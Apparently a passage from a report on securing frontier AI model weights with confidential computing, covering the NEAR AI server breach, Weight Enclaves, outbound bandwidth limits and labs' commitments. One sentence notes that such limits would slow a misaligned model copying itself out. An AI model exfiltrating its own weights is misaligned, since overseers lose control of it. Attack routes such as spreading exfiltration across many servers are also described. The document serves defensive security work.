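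A TEE does not stop an intruder who breaks into the approved serving software over the network. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes such an attack on NEAR AI, whose servers used SGLang. SGLang's function for updating a model's weights can execute incoming data as code. It needs an administrator password, but NEAR AI had never set one. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker used a flaw in NEAR AI's own proxy to reach an administrative function and ran malicious code. Code inside the serving software can read whatever that software has decrypted, which on a lab's server would include the weights. A company that reviewed NEAR AI's images had noted in August that the password was missing, but did not find the flaws that made this exploitable.

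A TEE cannot prevent distillation, in which a competitor sends a model many prompts through its public interface and trains another model on the answers. The answers have to leave the TEE because customers need them. The competitor does not get the weights but may reproduce much of what the model can do. Private inference could make distillation harder to detect, since a lab that cannot read prompts has to rely on account details and traffic volumes.

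The techniques behind a model can also leak without its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal these techniques and notes that a person can reveal some of the techniques in a brief conversation.

### Keys, approvals and narrow exits

Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose a small loading program that runs inside the TEE. It contains no secrets, gets the key through attestation and communicates with the outside only through one predefined channel. The same loader can serve many models, so it should change rarely enough for the lab to audit each change. Real serving software may be harder to keep stable. Meta, for example, releases new images weekly.

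The lab could run the key service on its own machine, where a cloud administrator cannot edit the policy, but it would then have to build the service securely and check attestation reports correctly. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the key service to run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server has to decrypt the weights. This is practical because a server needs the key only when it loads the model.

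Thiergart and colleagues would put every system that needs direct access to the weights into an isolated part of the lab's network, called a Weight Enclave (not an SGX enclave). Only tested and signed code runs there, and nobody may write code interactively. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one with the highest internal clearance. The lab can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between them. Researchers can still run untested code elsewhere on the network, without direct access to the weights.

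The draft standard also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave the Weight Enclave. At a limit of 100 kilobytes per second, copying a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would take about 116 days. A thief who compressed the weights to half a byte each would still need about 58 days. The limit works even if an intruder has broken the TEE without being noticed. It would also slow down a misaligned model that tried to copy itself out.

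At about four bytes per token, the same limit allows 25,000 tokens of text per second. That might be enough for a model that only the lab's staff use, but not for a popular public service. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. Their network also has no outside connections, and their main example is a lab close to automating AI research.

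If a public service limited each server separately, an intruder who controlled 1,000 servers could take a different thousandth of the weights from each and have the full set in under three hours.

### From recommendations to use

In May 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called for six new security measures. One is trusted computing for AI accelerators, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. Each GPU would prove its identity cryptographically, and the weights would stay encrypted until a GPU loaded them.

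RAND's report similarly made a strong recommendation to use confidential computing, where available, for its two highest security levels, provided that the TEE resists physical attacks, the encryption key originates and stays inside it, and the lab audits and signs the code in advance. SecurityWeek quotes the report's conclusion that protecting internet-connected models against the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible", and adds that some of the necessary measures, including suitable hardware, could take five years.

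Anthropic's 2025 paper with Pattern Labs turned these recommendations into a design, but left out training and the links between GPUs. Pattern Labs has since become Irregular, which calls confidential computing "a promising technology" that can form part of a system for securing weights. The SL5 draft followed in March 2026, from a task force that wants labs to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though this does not commit either company to the standard. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme with the same goal.

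Labs' public commitments mostly concern access rules and levels of security, and leave the choice of hardware open, including whether to use a TEE. In its security policy for data centres in other countries, OpenAI promises that nobody will get access without its direct approval and that it will review deployments in advance. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels to recommend how well the company should protect its models.

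OpenAI is at least preparing to use such hardware. It has advertised for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* to align new hardware with its "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements". TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports that OpenAI's hardware chief has called for secure execution paths in CPUs and accelerators. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that such a service would also make weights harder to steal, because a thief would have to break the same protections that hide users' prompts. The essay puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch one by mid-2027 at about 70 percent.

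Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, reported in October that Anthropic had bought Opaque, which works on protecting model weights. A month earlier, Opaque had released a developer preview of the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for releasing weights only to approved hardware. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, Opaque says it tested the procedure on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. However, the public demonstration uses synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key, and its 91 accompanying tests skip the cryptographic checks on the GPU.

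The acquisition does not show that Anthropic protects its own weights in this way. SiliconANGLE (2026) listed Anthropic among Opaque's customers in May, but Anthropic could be using Opaque's products for data other than weights. LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) describes the deal as intended to secure AI agents' workflows.

No frontier lab has published evidence that it serves its main models only from attested TEEs. A lab might do so without announcing it, but outsiders could not confirm it. The clearest examples of TEEs protecting secret weights in production come from smaller companies such as Deepgram. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it reported using simpler controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth.

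### Objections and replies

Confidential computing adds firmware and attestation services that a lab has to trust, and outsiders cannot inspect much of this code. On a rented server, the lab gains a lot in return because it no longer has to trust the hypervisor or the people who run it. In its own data centre, the lab gains protection only from its own administrators and intruders, so the added complexity is harder to justify.

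*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) points out that when a lab runs the same model on several kinds of chip, the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip and data centre that hold them. Moving most servers to TEEs does little good if a thief can copy the weights from the rest.

Confidential computing also makes it harder for engineers to diagnose faults and investigate break-ins. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* describes a confidential VM with no shell access and no open ports except those on an approved list. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the platform operator is responsible for incident response but must never see decrypted memory. If an intruder gets into the serving software, the operator may see strange traffic but cannot examine the program that is sending it.

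The lab can recover some of this ability by approving log messages in advance, as Meta does, and by reproducing faults on a test machine with worthless weights. Stored attestation reports also help investigators establish which software ran on a given day. But engineers under pressure may be tempted to turn the protection off. Miller reports that attackers breached a server at Phala that was running in a developer bypass mode. A key broker with a strict policy would not send weights to a machine in that mode.

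Physical access by a state is the hardest problem. Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, far more than an interposer attack requires. Current products do not meet RAND's condition that a TEE resist physical attacks, because chip makers exclude such attacks from their threat models. The SL5 draft therefore relies heavily on securing the building, with shielded rooms and at least two cleared people present whenever anyone is inside. It also calls for chip makers to add tamper protection that could erase secrets when someone interferes with an accelerator.

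These measures offer little protection against a court order to the operator. A TEE is more useful against a foreign state, because it can force the state's hackers to find an unpatched flaw or get someone into the building. An agent on site is more likely to be caught than a remote hacker.

The remaining objection is that a lab might do better to restrict accounts and networks first, because stealing an administrator's password is usually easier than breaking a TEE. OpenAI's research systems had many such controls in 2024, including identity checks, role-based permissions, separated networks and a key management service, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. Starting with these controls makes sense for a lab that runs its own servers, because without them an intruder could approve a malicious program or edit the key policy.

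The argument for securing accounts and networks first is weaker when the weights go to another company's data centre. The lab cannot vet every technician there or control the local network, so it needs attestation before it sends anything. Even a lab that starts with accounts and networks cannot postpone the hardware entirely. Thiergart and colleagues warn that chip makers take years to develop new security features, and that labs can influence those features only during chip design.
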